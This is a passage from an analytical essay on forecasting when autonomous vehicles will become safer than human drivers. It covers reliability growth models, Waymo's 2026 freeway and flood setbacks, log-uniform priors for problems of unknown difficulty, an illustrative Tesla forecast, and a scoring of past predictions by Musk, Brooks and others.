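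In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues used Waymo's data to choose among eight models. The data covered 528 disengagements over 51 months of testing. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month. After each disengagement, they used the models to predict how far the cars would go before the next one, then compared the predictions with the distance in the data.

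The five models they present gave different predictions, with Goel–Okumoto the most optimistic and Littlewood's among the more pessimistic. The researchers then recalibrated every model by correcting for its past errors. After that, four of the five gave similar predictions, with a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. Goel–Okumoto was still too optimistic, and over the last part of the record it was less accurate than the other four. This is modest evidence that Waymo's repairs were bringing diminishing returns, as they would with a long tail. The evidence covers disengagements, not crashes, at one company before 2019.

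Zhao and colleagues recommend the models for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. That decision depends on a prediction made just after the latest software change, and if the change made the car worse, the model would keep predicting improvement until the next failure. Their follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), adds that a trend towards reliability doesn't mean every update is an improvement. Extrapolating safely would require a sound argument that each update reduces dangerous failures, and they describe such an argument as not yet invented and perhaps infeasible.

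The difficulty is greater for learned systems than for conventional programs. Correcting one faulty line usually leaves the rest of a program unchanged, so it is roughly right to treat faults as separate. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the repair, and may also fail to fix the original problem. Koopman speculates that failed repairs are more likely in systems that use a single network to go from camera images to steering, because engineers can't easily work out which training examples would remove an unwanted behaviour. Growth models are most believable for a learned system when engineers make small changes, retest old failures after each one and keep the cars on the same roads.

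### New layers in Waymo's service

Some problems appear only once nobody is sitting behind the wheel. Understanding AI's 2023 article *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated* describes San Francisco firefighters who broke the front window of a Cruise car to stop it driving over their hoses. Another Cruise car drove through police caution tape, which wrapped around its roof sensors. A supervising driver would have taken over well before that point, so supervised driving, including Tesla's billions of miles, yields little data on what the software would have done next.

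Unknown problems can be more dangerous on freeways than on city streets. On a city street, a confused driverless car can slow down, stop and ask for remote assistance, so many of these problems only cause delays. Understanding AI said Waymo and Cruise were probably staying off freeways because a car can't safely do this at high speed.

By May 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers on freeways in four areas. On 19 May a passenger in the Bay Area posted a video and wrote that his Waymo had sped through a closed construction zone, knocking through cones and swerving around trucks while police chased it. According to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026), a second video showed that a remote operator had taken over the car before the episode began. If so, the software may not have been solely responsible for the failure.

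Two days later Waymo suspended its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction zones, but did not cite a specific incident. According to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the company replied that its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. A large fleet reaches rare failures quickly. If the software mishandled one zone in 100,000, it would fail about once every ten days.

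Floods exposed another gap that spring. On 20 April an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed, and drove into it. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, restricted where they could drive when such flooding was likely. This reduced the danger by shrinking the operating domain, but it did not solve the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) adds that Waymo paused its service in Atlanta after another car stopped in floodwater, and connects the setbacks with rapid expansion.

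Waymo later returned to the freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists freeway service in five of the company's 13 operating areas, now including Austin. But on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) attributes the order to repeated incidents in construction zones, and Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, also mentions trouble with emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, although EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that it would continue testing with trained specialists.

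The problem Waymo tried to fix in May was still there in November. Either the new software didn't work as intended, or construction zones vary more than its engineers had allowed for. The difference matters for a forecast because a faulty fix causes a delay of months, while a long tail of unusual construction zones could cause one of years. Neither explanation means that Waymo's cars crash more often on freeways than human drivers do. By the time of the May pause, federal data showed no Waymo incident related to freeway construction in Phoenix.

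School buses may be a clearer case of a repair that failed. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He also warns about events that affect many cars at once, such as a power cut. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for remote help once an hour and each request takes two minutes. About 33 assistants would be busy at a time. If a power cut made all 1,000 cars ask within ten minutes, the company would need 200 assistants, a surge that could not be predicted from a log of isolated incidents.

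But news of failures can also make people too pessimistic. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo should encounter a once-in-100-million-mile event about twice a year, whereas Google's early fleet would probably never have encountered one. If a company's mileage quadruples while the rate of new problems per mile halves, the public will hear of twice as many new problems even though the system is improving.

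### Whether a system can handle situations it has never met

Optimists reply that a car doesn't need a separate repair for every situation. A person who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows to avoid it, and a system that has learned to avoid large objects might do the same. The length of the tail therefore depends on how well the system generalises, as well as on what happens on the road. If each repair in Koopman's 100,000-kind world also fixed 999 related kinds, engineers would need only 100 repairs, and that world would behave like his 100-kind one.

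Entry into new cities is a reasonable test of this, because each new city has streets and local habits that the software has not encountered. Waymo spent years in one part of the Phoenix area before it offered paid driverless rides there in 2020, but by November 2026 it had 13 operating areas. Early results from Atlanta and Austin show reductions in injury crashes at least as large as the reduction for its whole fleet. These results would be hard to explain if most of what the software had learned applied only to Phoenix and San Francisco.

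But Waymo chose those cities and prepared for them before opening its service, so they don't test how the software would perform in an unfamiliar place. Floodwater also forced Waymo to stop its service in Atlanta. The software's ability to avoid ordinary collisions seems to have carried over better than its ability to recognise unusual hazards.

The results also include the effect of remote assistance. Koopman thinks that robotaxis currently rely on people to supply the common sense the cars lack, which works only if a car detects that it needs help. He considers such detection far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In the earlier example, a car met a new kind of situation every 2,500 miles. If it always got good advice when it asked in time, it would mishandle one situation every 250,000 miles if it recognised 99% of them in time,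 but one every 25,000 miles if it recognised 90%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* cautiously calculates how much death-free driving in one city can reduce the testing needed in another. It assumes an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death in city A, the assessor could be 95% confident that the cars' death rate there was no higher than the human one. If the assessor were certain that the cars were at least as safe in city B as in city A, they would need no further testing. If they were 99% confident of this, they would need about 19 million more miles without a death in city B, and if they were 80% confident, about 170 million.

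The last figure is, oddly, higher than the 69 million miles that city A needed, because the calculation does not count the cars' design as separate evidence for city B. It uses only the 80% confidence that B is no worse than A, and assumes the worst about everything left uncertain. A less cautious assessor would require fewer miles, but would still need some reason to believe that the cars will face no important unexpected problems in city B.

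A company could look for that reason in its own logs by counting the new kinds of problem in its first million miles in each city. If the counts were 400, 200 and 100, and kept halving, it could expect about 800 kinds in total, however many cities it entered. If they were 400, 360 and 324, and kept falling by a tenth, the total would be 4,000. Nobody could use crash totals to distinguish these two cases, because most new problems never cause a crash.

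## Turning unknown difficulty into a range of dates

Forecasters can apply the Good–Turing estimate to a driving log to measure how often new kinds of problem still turn up, but not how much work remains. To forecast a date, they have to assign probabilities to the total amount of work required. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a way to do this in a series of posts for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He wanted to help people choose between research problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows even roughly what success would cost.

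### A threshold nobody can see

Cotton-Barratt assumes that every problem has a difficulty D, and that people make no progress on the solution until they have spent D units of effort, when they solve it completely. He is interested in problems where D is hard to estimate. Giving a laptop to every child is not one of them, because planners could estimate its difficulty fairly well, even though it is hard. As a rough test of whether a problem qualifies, a forecaster should give at most a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X, whatever the value of X.

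Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should get the same answer whether she counts effort in engineer-hours or engineer-years. This requirement leads to a family of curves called power laws. The simplest is the log-uniform prior, a starting assumption that gives equal probability to each tenfold range of difficulty, so the difficulty D is as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

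Few forecasters are that ignorant. They have scraps of evidence, which Cotton-Barratt thinks are usually too messy to write down as an exact curve. But if they don't know the order of magnitude, their beliefs should form a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. He replaces the hump with a flat-topped box that runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could plausibly be needed. In the example he draws, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. It also gives a short formula:

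chance of success by the time total effort reaches z = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Self-driving only partly fits this picture. Engineers can see a car improve long before it is safe enough, so they have more evidence than success or failure alone. But the forecast is still for a yes-or-no event, the car's crash risk falling below the human benchmark.

The formula also assumes that people would recognise success, which they might not with self-driving. According to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, nobody should now expect a mistake even in 100 typical rides. "No success yet" therefore has to mean that the evidence shows a system is still worse than human drivers, not just that nobody has proved it better.

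### Ten units spent without success

Suppose a team first thinks a problem will take between 1 and 1,000 units of effort, where a unit might be a thousand engineer-years, and gives each tenfold range a third of the probability. This roughly meets Cotton-Barratt's test. If the team then spends 10 units and fails, it can rule out difficulties below 10, and the remaining probability covers the range from 10 to 1,000.

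The chance of success within the next 10 units, which would double the total, is ln 2 ÷ ln 100, or about 15%. The median total is 100, the square root of 10 × 1,000. The mean is (1,000 − 10) ÷ ln 100, or about 215, because the hardest cases raise the average.

To turn effort into dates, the forecaster needs to know how fast effort is growing. Cotton-Barratt shows that if it grows exponentially, the box gives every year the same chance of success, as seen from today, until effort reaches the upper limit. If total effort doubles every three years, it grows a hundredfold in 3 × log₂ 100, or about 20 years. The date is equally likely to fall anywhere in those 20 years, and the median is 10 years away.

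The table repeats the calculation with an upper limit of 10,000.

| Total effort | Years from now | Chance of success by then, if the limit is 1,000 | Chance if the limit is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 316 | 15 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 30 | | 100% |

The team has observed nothing that distinguishes the last two columns. Raising the limit tenfold cuts the chance of success in the next three years only from 15% to 10%, and moves the median date from 10 years away to 15. But it raises the mean total effort nearly sevenfold, from 215 to about 1,450. This method therefore gives fairly dependable forecasts for the next few years, but much less dependable estimates of the average effort or the latest date.

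The dates stay this close together only because effort keeps doubling. If the team stayed at its starting rate of about 2.3 units of effort a year, the median would be 39 years away with a limit of 1,000 and more than 130 years away with a limit of 10,000.

### When a box is the wrong shape

Because the box ends at a fixed limit, each year of failure oddly makes the expected wait shorter. If the team fails for ten more years, its total reaches 100, only ten years remain before the limit, and the median is five years away.

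*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) used a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, to predict when researchers will know how much work remains before artificial general intelligence. A shape parameter, α, sets how thick the distribution's tail is. Cotton-Barratt notes that after z units without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α ÷ z, compared with 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z)) for the box. With z at 10 and y at 1,000, the two chances are equal if α is about 0.22. The Pareto curve then gives a 14% chance of success in the next three years, a median of about 14 years, and a 5% chance that the work takes more than 60 years, which the box had ruled out. After ten years of failure, the median would still be 14 years away. That seems closer to how an onion problem feels to the people working on it, although Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to name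 an upper limit than a value for α.

A forecaster who uses either curve assumes that the problem has a solution. To allow for the chance that it doesn't, the forecaster can put only part of the probability inside the range. In a rough calculation for fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposes a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times today's level. Using the same 50% in the team's case would put 2.5% of the probability on each of 20 years, leaving the other half for later or never.

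Forecasters sometimes know part of a task's difficulty. If a task includes 1,000 units of routine work as well as an unknown part, the total can't be below 1,000 and may well be only a little above it. A slow but reliable method may also limit how long the task can take. Waymo's expansion looks a bit like this, since a company could map and test one city after another even if nobody ever builds a car that can learn to drive anywhere at once. A forecast for "the fifty largest US cities" would therefore put some probability near the time this slow method would take. The method is less useful for forecasting "anywhere a person can drive".

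Two rival theories of a problem can also produce a forecast with two peaks and a gap between them. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, which is about humanity's prospects for a very good future, warns that a middling probability may combine some credence that the goal is almost impossible with some that it is very easy. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that cameras are sufficient for self-driving and the total is between 10 and 50 units, and a 50% chance that they are not and the total is between 1,000 and 10,000. Success would then come either within 7 years or between 20 and 30 years from now. If the forecaster reported only a median of "about 13 years", they would be giving a date when they are sure success won't come.

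Failure may also reflect a bad approach more than a hard problem. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models a solver who can't tell whether the approach or the problem is to blame, and so alternates between new ideas and old ones. If half of the team's 10 units went into a method it has since abandoned, it might reasonably count only 5. The chance of success in the next 10 units is then ln 3 ÷ ln 200, or 21%, up from 15%. Tesla, for example, abandoned its hand-written highway rules, and outsiders can't say how much of that work carried over.

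### Many problems at once

Driving involves many problems, and in another post Cotton-Barratt considers fields like this. If the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable, each doubling of total effort should yield roughly the same benefit. He tried a case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and effort shared equally among those still unsolved. In that case, 58 problems were solved after 1,000 units of effort and 81 after 2,000.

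In his example, progress slows less than the rule predicts because the effort is divided among fewer and fewer problems. He doubts that this happens in real fields, where more work usually raises more questions. This is the onion problem again, and it is a reason not to count on faster progress near the end. One of his assumptions also fails for driving, because the common failures that engineers find first are the most valuable to fix.

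It's also hard to say what counts as effort. Musk has measured it in miles. According to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles*, a vendor's blog post, he said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of data, up from his earlier estimate of 6 billion. Tesla's fleet had already passed 6 billion and was 2 to 3 billion short of the new target. It reached 10 billion on 4 May, but customers still had to supervise their cars that autumn, so nobody knew how many more miles were needed. A forecaster who treated miles as effort and allowed for up to 100 times as many would have given a 15% chance that the next 10 billion would be enough. But miles are a poor measure of effort, because the software may learn very little from a billion miles on familiar motorways.

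### How far apart informed people can be

Jim Keller, a chip designer who led Tesla's Autopilot hardware work until 2018, said in a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jim Keller*, that people don't have to be especially smart to drive. He said the big problem in road safety was attention, which computers are very good at. He described other cars as "ballistic things" whose tracks and likely changes of speed a computer can calculate, on roads that engineers can map in advance. Fridman said that a car must infer what is hidden from view as well as recognise objects, and he thought it needs theories about what other people are doing, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

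Keller accepted that the systems of the day couldn't drive if driving required explaining why someone had cut in, but he didn't think it did, because people mostly repeat a large number of patterns. He and Fridman therefore disagreed about whether predicting how people move is enough, or whether a car must also understand what they intend. Keller suspected that within ten years people would take self-driving for granted, as a $50 part. Fridman said "probably", but still held that systems involving human behaviour are harder than they look. Electrek thought both had valid points about the timeline, and highlighted Keller's remark that progress disappoints in the short run and surprises in the long run.

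Events since then have partly supported both. Waymo's large reductions in crashes at intersections and with pedestrians suggest that software can predict ordinary movement very well, regardless of what it understands. Waymo's trouble with school buses and construction zones fits Fridman's view better, because in both cases the car has to understand what other people want it to do.

Neither man gave numbers in the example's units, but suppose Keller's view implies a total of 10 to 100 units and Fridman's implies 100 to 1,000. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance has the log-uniform prior from 10 to 1,000. If Keller is right, success comes in the next ten years, and if Fridman is right, it comes in the ten years after that. A reader who is 80% confident in Keller gets a median wait of just over 6 years, and one who is 80% confident in Fridman gets nearly 14.

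### Adding the other unknowns

Besides the amount of work, a forecaster doesn't know how fast effort will grow, which depends partly on funding. If total effort doubles every five years instead of every three, the median in the first example moves from 10 years to almost 17, a bigger change than came from raising the upper limit tenfold. A new method could remove much of the work at once. A serious accident could stop a company's testing for a year or frighten off its investors.

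The crossing date depends on crash risk, not on whether driverless cars are allowed on the road. A city's ban therefore delays the crossing only if it slows the company's learning, as California's order in November might slow Waymo's on freeways. A ban has a much larger effect on when anyone can show that the crossing has happened.

Combining the worst case for every unknown gives a range that is far too wide, because independent unknowns rarely all go wrong together. When each one multiplies the time left, the combined factor is

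exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)² + (ln c)²))

where a, b and c are the separate factors, all covering the same probability, say 90%. Suppose the central estimate is 10 years. The amount of work could make it three times longer or shorter, and funding and regulation could each change it by a factor of 1.5. The combined factor is about 3.5, for a range of roughly 3 to 35 years. Multiplying the three factors would give 6.75, and a range of 18 months to 68 years. The work alone already gave a factor of 3, so the other two add little. A forecaster with a week to spare should spend it on the largest uncertainty.

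This holds only if the unknowns are independent, and some of them aren't. If the driving problem turns out to be harder than expected, serious accidents become more likely, investors lose patience and regulators get stricter. In the extreme case where all the unknowns move together, the factor is 6.75. The true factor is probably between that and the formula's result, which is a reason to report a somewhat wider range.

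### An illustrative forecast for Tesla

The same steps can turn the earlier starting figure for Tesla into a range of dates. The forecast is for the software driving unsupervised on ordinary city streets, and the human benchmark is one crash of any severity per 200,000 miles. The probabilities below are illustrative judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

The starting figure was one prevented crash per 5,000 miles at the end of 2026, with a range from 500 to 50,000 miles. The central figure gets a probability of 50% here, and each end of the range gets 25%. Starting from 5,000 miles leaves 1.6 nines to gain, starting from 500 leaves 2.6, and starting from 50,000 leaves 0.6.

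A pace of two years per nine matches Karpathy's experience and the older data from Tesla owners. Newer owner data suggest a slower pace. In a 2026 blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth fits a trend in which the distance between critical interventions doubles every 0.97 years, or one nine every 3.2 years. The long-tail example in the previous section gave five years per nine. These three values are about evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so giving each a third of the probability approximates a log-uniform prior.

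| Miles per prevented crash, end of 2026 | 2 years per nine | 3.2 years per nine | 5 years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (25%) | early 2032 | spring 2035 | start of 2040 |
| 5,000 (50%) | early 2030 | early 2032 | start of 2035 |
| 50,000 (25%) | early 2028 | end of 2028 | start of 2030 |

Each cell in the middle row has a probability of one sixth, and each of the remaining cells has a probability of one twelfth. Adding these probabilities in order of date gives a median of early 2032. The chance that the crossing has happened first passes 10% at the end of 2028, when it reaches 17%, and first passes 90% in spring 2035.

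Outside events can widen the range. If there is a one-in-four chance that a new method halves the time left, and an independent one-in-four chance that an accident, a funding cut or a regulator's order adds two years, the median doesn't move. But the 10% date moves earlier, to summer 2028, and the 90% date moves later, to the start of 2037, so the range grows from just over six years to a little over eight.

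Finally, the software may level off before it reaches the benchmark. Giving that a 20% chance changes the later dates most.

| Crossing by the end of | If the software doesn't level off | With a 20% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 17% | 14% |
| 2030 | 42% | 33% |
| 2032 | 67% | 53% |
| 2035 | 89% | 71% |
| 2040 | 98% | 79% |

The median is still early 2032, but there is no longer any year by which the crossing is 90% likely. The steps between rows are too rough because each unknown has only two or three values. A computer could draw thousands of values for each and smooth the steps, but the probabilities would still be guesses.

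The choice of prior matters here too. If the slower paces were 5 and 12.5 years per nine instead of 3.2 and 5, the median of the first Tesla table would move from early 2032 to the second half of 2034, and its 90% date from 2035 to 2047. Nobody has the data to rule out a pace of 12.5 years per nine, because that pace would show up only in nines Tesla hasn't reached.

Some newer evidence favours the bottom row of that table. Roth gives Tesla's latest software 1,950 miles per critical intervention in June 2026, on a mixture of roads. If one intervention in 6 to 45 prevented a crash, as the comparison with Waymo suggested, that would mean 12,000 to 88,000 miles per prevented crash. But volunteers supply these data, and small samples can mislead. An early release appeared to go 9,300 city miles between critical interventions, based on a handful of drives, before the figure settled between about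 1,500 and 2,000. Tesla's driverless cars have gone about 80,000 miles per reported incident, which is also encouraging, although they drive on easier roads and have remote drivers. That figure is unstable too, since Motorhead counts three such incidents a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

Roth forecasts that Tesla will reach about 48,000 miles per critical intervention in 2031, with a 90% range from 2030 to 2033. That target is an estimate of how well Waymo's cars were doing when Waymo removed its safety drivers, so the forecast isn't for when Tesla's cars will become safer than human drivers. The range also looks too narrow. Roth fits the trend to six points and says that by 2032 the 90% interval for miles per critical intervention covers about two orders of magnitude. At 3.2 years per nine (a tenfold improvement), that corresponds to a range of more than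 six years rather than three.

### Whether to give a date at all

The obvious objection is that the forecast depends mostly on the prior, which somebody made up. Suppose the team that has spent 10 units treats every total between 10 and 1,000 as equally likely, instead of treating every tenfold range as equally likely. The chance of success in the next 10 units falls from 15% to 1%, and the median date moves from 10 years to 17. Both priors look neutral, and the team can't run any experiment today that would show which is better.

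One reason to prefer the log-uniform curve is that treating all totals as equally likely puts 91% of the probability above 100 units. It would be strange for someone who says she doesn't know the order of magnitude to be that confident that the problem is very hard. This argument supports the curve's shape more than any particular limits. Cotton-Barratt admits that a log-uniform curve can't go on forever in both directions, because its probabilities wouldn't add up to 100%, so someone has to choose where it starts and ends.

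Forecasters can make that choice less arbitrary by looking at other problems. Tom Davidson did this for artificial general intelligence in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He deliberately ignored almost everything except how much time, research labor and computing power had gone into the problem without success, and he chose his starting probabilities using similar cases and common sense. But people can disagree about which cases are similar, and few problems closely resemble self-driving.

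The logarithm also limits the effect of a bad guess, at least for near dates. Cotton-Barratt argues that if a problem might be easy, uncertainty about its difficulty is unlikely to change the value of working on it by more than about a factor of ten. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar claim, that the progress from a given percentage increase in resources varies by only two or three orders of magnitude between problems. These bounds are more useful for comparing charities, where other estimates may be off by a factor of a million, than for predicting whether a self-driving car will arrive in 2030 or 2047.

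Refusing to give a date doesn't avoid judging the odds, because people still have to make decisions that depend on them. Cotton-Barratt makes this point about research funding. Suppose a transport agency can spend $10 million now to prepare for unsupervised private cars, and would lose $50 million if they became safe enough within five years and it wasn't ready. Preparing is worth the money if the chance that they become safe enough in that time is above 20%. An agency that waits because "nobody can know" is acting as if the chance were lower, but nobody can challenge its estimate because it never stated one. People who object to giving dates do have a point about how others use them, because "a median of 2032, on an invented prior" soon becomes "2032" in a headline.

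The reply is right, but it proves less than forecasters sometimes want. The agency needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 20%, not the median date or the month. In the Tesla illustration, the chance by the end of 2031 is between 35% and 40% even with the allowance for levelling off, so the agency should prepare. It would reach the same decision if the true chance were only two-thirds of that. If its threshold had been 35%, the forecast would have been too close to the threshold to help.

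A forecaster who can't defend a date for when self-driving cars will become safer than human drivers can still forecast when the remaining work will become clear, as Fallenstein and Mennen did for artificial general intelligence. In the passage that MIRI's *New Paper* quotes, they compare this to predicting when a plane "will start taxiing to the runway" instead of when it will take off. Tesla might reach that point when its driverless cars have covered tens of millions of miles on ordinary city streets, without remote drivers, and the number of new kinds of problem per million miles has fallen steadily for several years. A forecaster could then estimate the remaining work from that record and rely much less on the prior.

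## Scoring past forecasts

Nobody can check the previous section's Tesla forecast for years, but the deadlines of many older forecasts about self-driving cars have passed. Comparing those forecasts with what happened gives a rough idea of how much to trust a new one.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, you need to know the event, the deadline and how likely the forecaster thought it was. Most public forecasts leave out at least one of these. In January 2022 Musk told investors "I would be shocked" if Tesla did not achieve self-driving that was safer than a human that year. Electrek pointed out that he didn't say how he would measure safety, or whether Tesla would take over responsibility from the driver. Tesla already had a usable measure, the distance driven between interventions. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk admits self-driving is harder than he thought*, Tesla had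 told California's regulator that its system would need to go one to two million miles without an intervention before it could count as more than driver assistance. Anyone could have scored a forecast of a million miles per intervention by December 2022, provided Tesla published its intervention rate.

When a forecaster gives a probability, a common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

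The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens by the deadline and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If Musk's "I would be shocked" meant he was 95% sure of success in 2022, his forecast scored 0.90, while a doubter who gave a 5% chance scored 0.0025. A single score is weak evidence of skill because an event with a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty, so averages over many forecasts are more informative.

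If a forecast gives no probability, one can still score it by dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait. A company that promises a service in one year and starts it after four has an overrun factor of 4. If the event hasn't happened yet, the wait so far gives a minimum for the factor.

### Dates and outcomes

| Made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Daimler's chairman: fully autonomous vehicles could be ready | 2025 | Missed |
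| December 2015 | Google: hopes to commercialise its driverless technology | 2020 | Met in part of the Phoenix area |
| December 2015 | Musk: "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | Ford: start selling cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Missed |
| 2016 | Lyft: most rides on its network in self-driving cars | 2021 | Missed |
| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | December 2017 | Missed |
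| 2017 | Waymo staff: nine cities within 18 months | Mid-2019 at the latest | Missed, reached in 2026 |
| January 2018 | Brooks: driverless taxis in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 | | Right |
| January 2018 | Brooks: driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off no earlier than 2032 | | Probably wrong |
| 2018 | Cruise: commercial driverless service | 2019 | Missed, paid rides from 2022 |
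| November 2018 | Musk: full self-driving "next year" | December 2019 | Missed |
| March 2019 | Urmson: tens of thousands of self-driving vehicles within five years | March 2024 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed, there were none |
| December 2019 | Urmson: the first few hundred or thousand within five years | December 2024 | Met |
| July 2020 | Musk: "basic functionality" for level 5 complete | December 2020 | Missed |
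| January 2021 | Musk: "highly confident" of reliability above a human's | December 2021 | Missed |
| January 2022 | Musk: "shocked" if not safer than a human | December 2022 | Missed |
| July 2023 | Musk: "better than human by the end of this year" | December 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Musk: paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Began on time with safety monitors, without them in January 2026 |

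Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, notes that Musk had forecast five or six years only 15 months before. By the time he forecast two years, he thought that Tesla had "all the pieces" and that the problem was much easier than people believed. Both forecasts were too short, but the overrun factor is at least 5.5 for the later one and only about 2 so far for the earlier one.

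He also knew about the long tail of rare driving situations. In the same interview he dismissed a hacker's home-made self-driving car because it could not handle the world's "8 billion corner cases", and said that demonstrations were easy and production software was hard. Evidently he still could not predict how long those cases would take to deal with.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the misses that followed. The table includes forecasts of roughly the same achievement for the ends of 2017, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023, and Musk made each one after the previous deadline had passed. If each forecast had a 50% chance of coming true, he would miss all six one time in 64, and if each had an 80% chance, one time in 15,625. The misses have common causes, but that doesn't change the calculation, because Musk could take the earlier failures into account each time.

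Musk kept making short forecasts even after admitting that the problem was hard. In 2018, Inverse reported that he had called a general solution "extremely difficult". In November of that year, he expected one in 2019. In July 2021, a customer mocked the latest overdue software update by naming his car "two weeks", the wait Musk had last promised. Musk replied that he "didn't expect it to be so hard" and that nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality. Six months later, he made the forecast that he said he would be shocked to miss.

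Waymo's employees were also overconfident, in private as well as in public. According to Autoblog, staff in 2017 often talked about having solved "99% of the problem", and someone told a new recruit to expect robotaxis in nine cities within 18 months. In 2021 the service still operated only in the Phoenix area, and the unsolved 1% included construction crews, cyclists and left turns. Waymo passed nine cities in 2026, which took about six times as long as the recruit had been told. If the 99% meant reliability, it was two nines in Karpathy's march of nines, and a system that needed five or six nines would have been 33% to 40% of the way there.

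Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and founded several robot companies, has kept a slide of 20 predictions by executives that he copied from a web page in March 2017. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that 18 of them were due by 2025 and that none has come true. The executives were all judging the same technology at about the same time, so these failures are not independent. Some executives changed their minds before their deadlines. Brooks (2020) reports that Daimler's chief executive announced a "reality check" on self-driving in November 2019.

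The forecasts that came true tended to claim less. Google's hope for 2020 came true only because Waymo began selling driverless rides in one part of the Phoenix area that year. Waymo promised to open in two new cities in 2025 and did, but by then it had already launched in other cities.

The accuracy of Chris Urmson's forecasts also depends on how widespread he said self-driving cars would be. At Google he had hoped his son wouldn't need a driving licence when he turned 16 in 2019. In an interview, *Five questions for autonomous car pioneer Chris Urmson* (2018), he no longer expected widespread use by then, only some places where his son could get around without driving. In May 2019 Brooks highlighted Urmson's new estimate that self-driving cars would spread over 30 to 50 years. A reader replied with other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, and in one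 case tens of thousands of vehicles. That December, in Sequoia Capital's *MEET Chris* (2019), he expected "the first few hundred or thousand" within five years. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025, so this last forecast was right, while tens of thousands was roughly ten times too high. Nobody can score the 30-to-50-year estimate until 2049.

Few of these claims forecast when self-driving cars would become safer than human drivers. Judging by the IIHS study, a 2016 prediction that driverless cars in a few cities would have fewer injury crashes than human drivers by 2024 would have been right. Musk did predict that self-driving cars would become safer than human drivers, but he was referring to cars that weren't limited to certain places or conditions.

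### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. In most of those about self-driving, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year. If Brooks writes 2028 and the event comes in 2060, he is still right. A good score therefore shows that he wasn't too pessimistic, but his dates may still have been far too early.

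Brooks's best prediction was that driverless taxis would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025. They did so in 2026, although he had imagined cars that would have human drivers for part of the day. In 2019 he also predicted, correctly, that Tesla would have no robotaxis at the end of 2020, when Musk had predicted a million. He predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked that prediction correct about 18 months early because he thought Waymo could not go from ten cities to 50 during 2027. He is very likely right, but under strict scoring the prediction stays open until the end of 2027.

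The prediction for 2032 has gone worse. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major city, even within a restricted part of one, before that year. By January 2025 he was writing that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because people help the cars remotely and because the cars stop in fewer places than a human driver would, and rarely drop him right at his house.

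Brooks has a reasonable case that "driverless" meant something stronger in 2018. However, when he judged the 50-city prediction in 2026, he counted services with remote help. This did not change the result, since Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, only the complaint about stopping places would remain. A scorer who applies one definition throughout should probably count the 2032 prediction as a miss.

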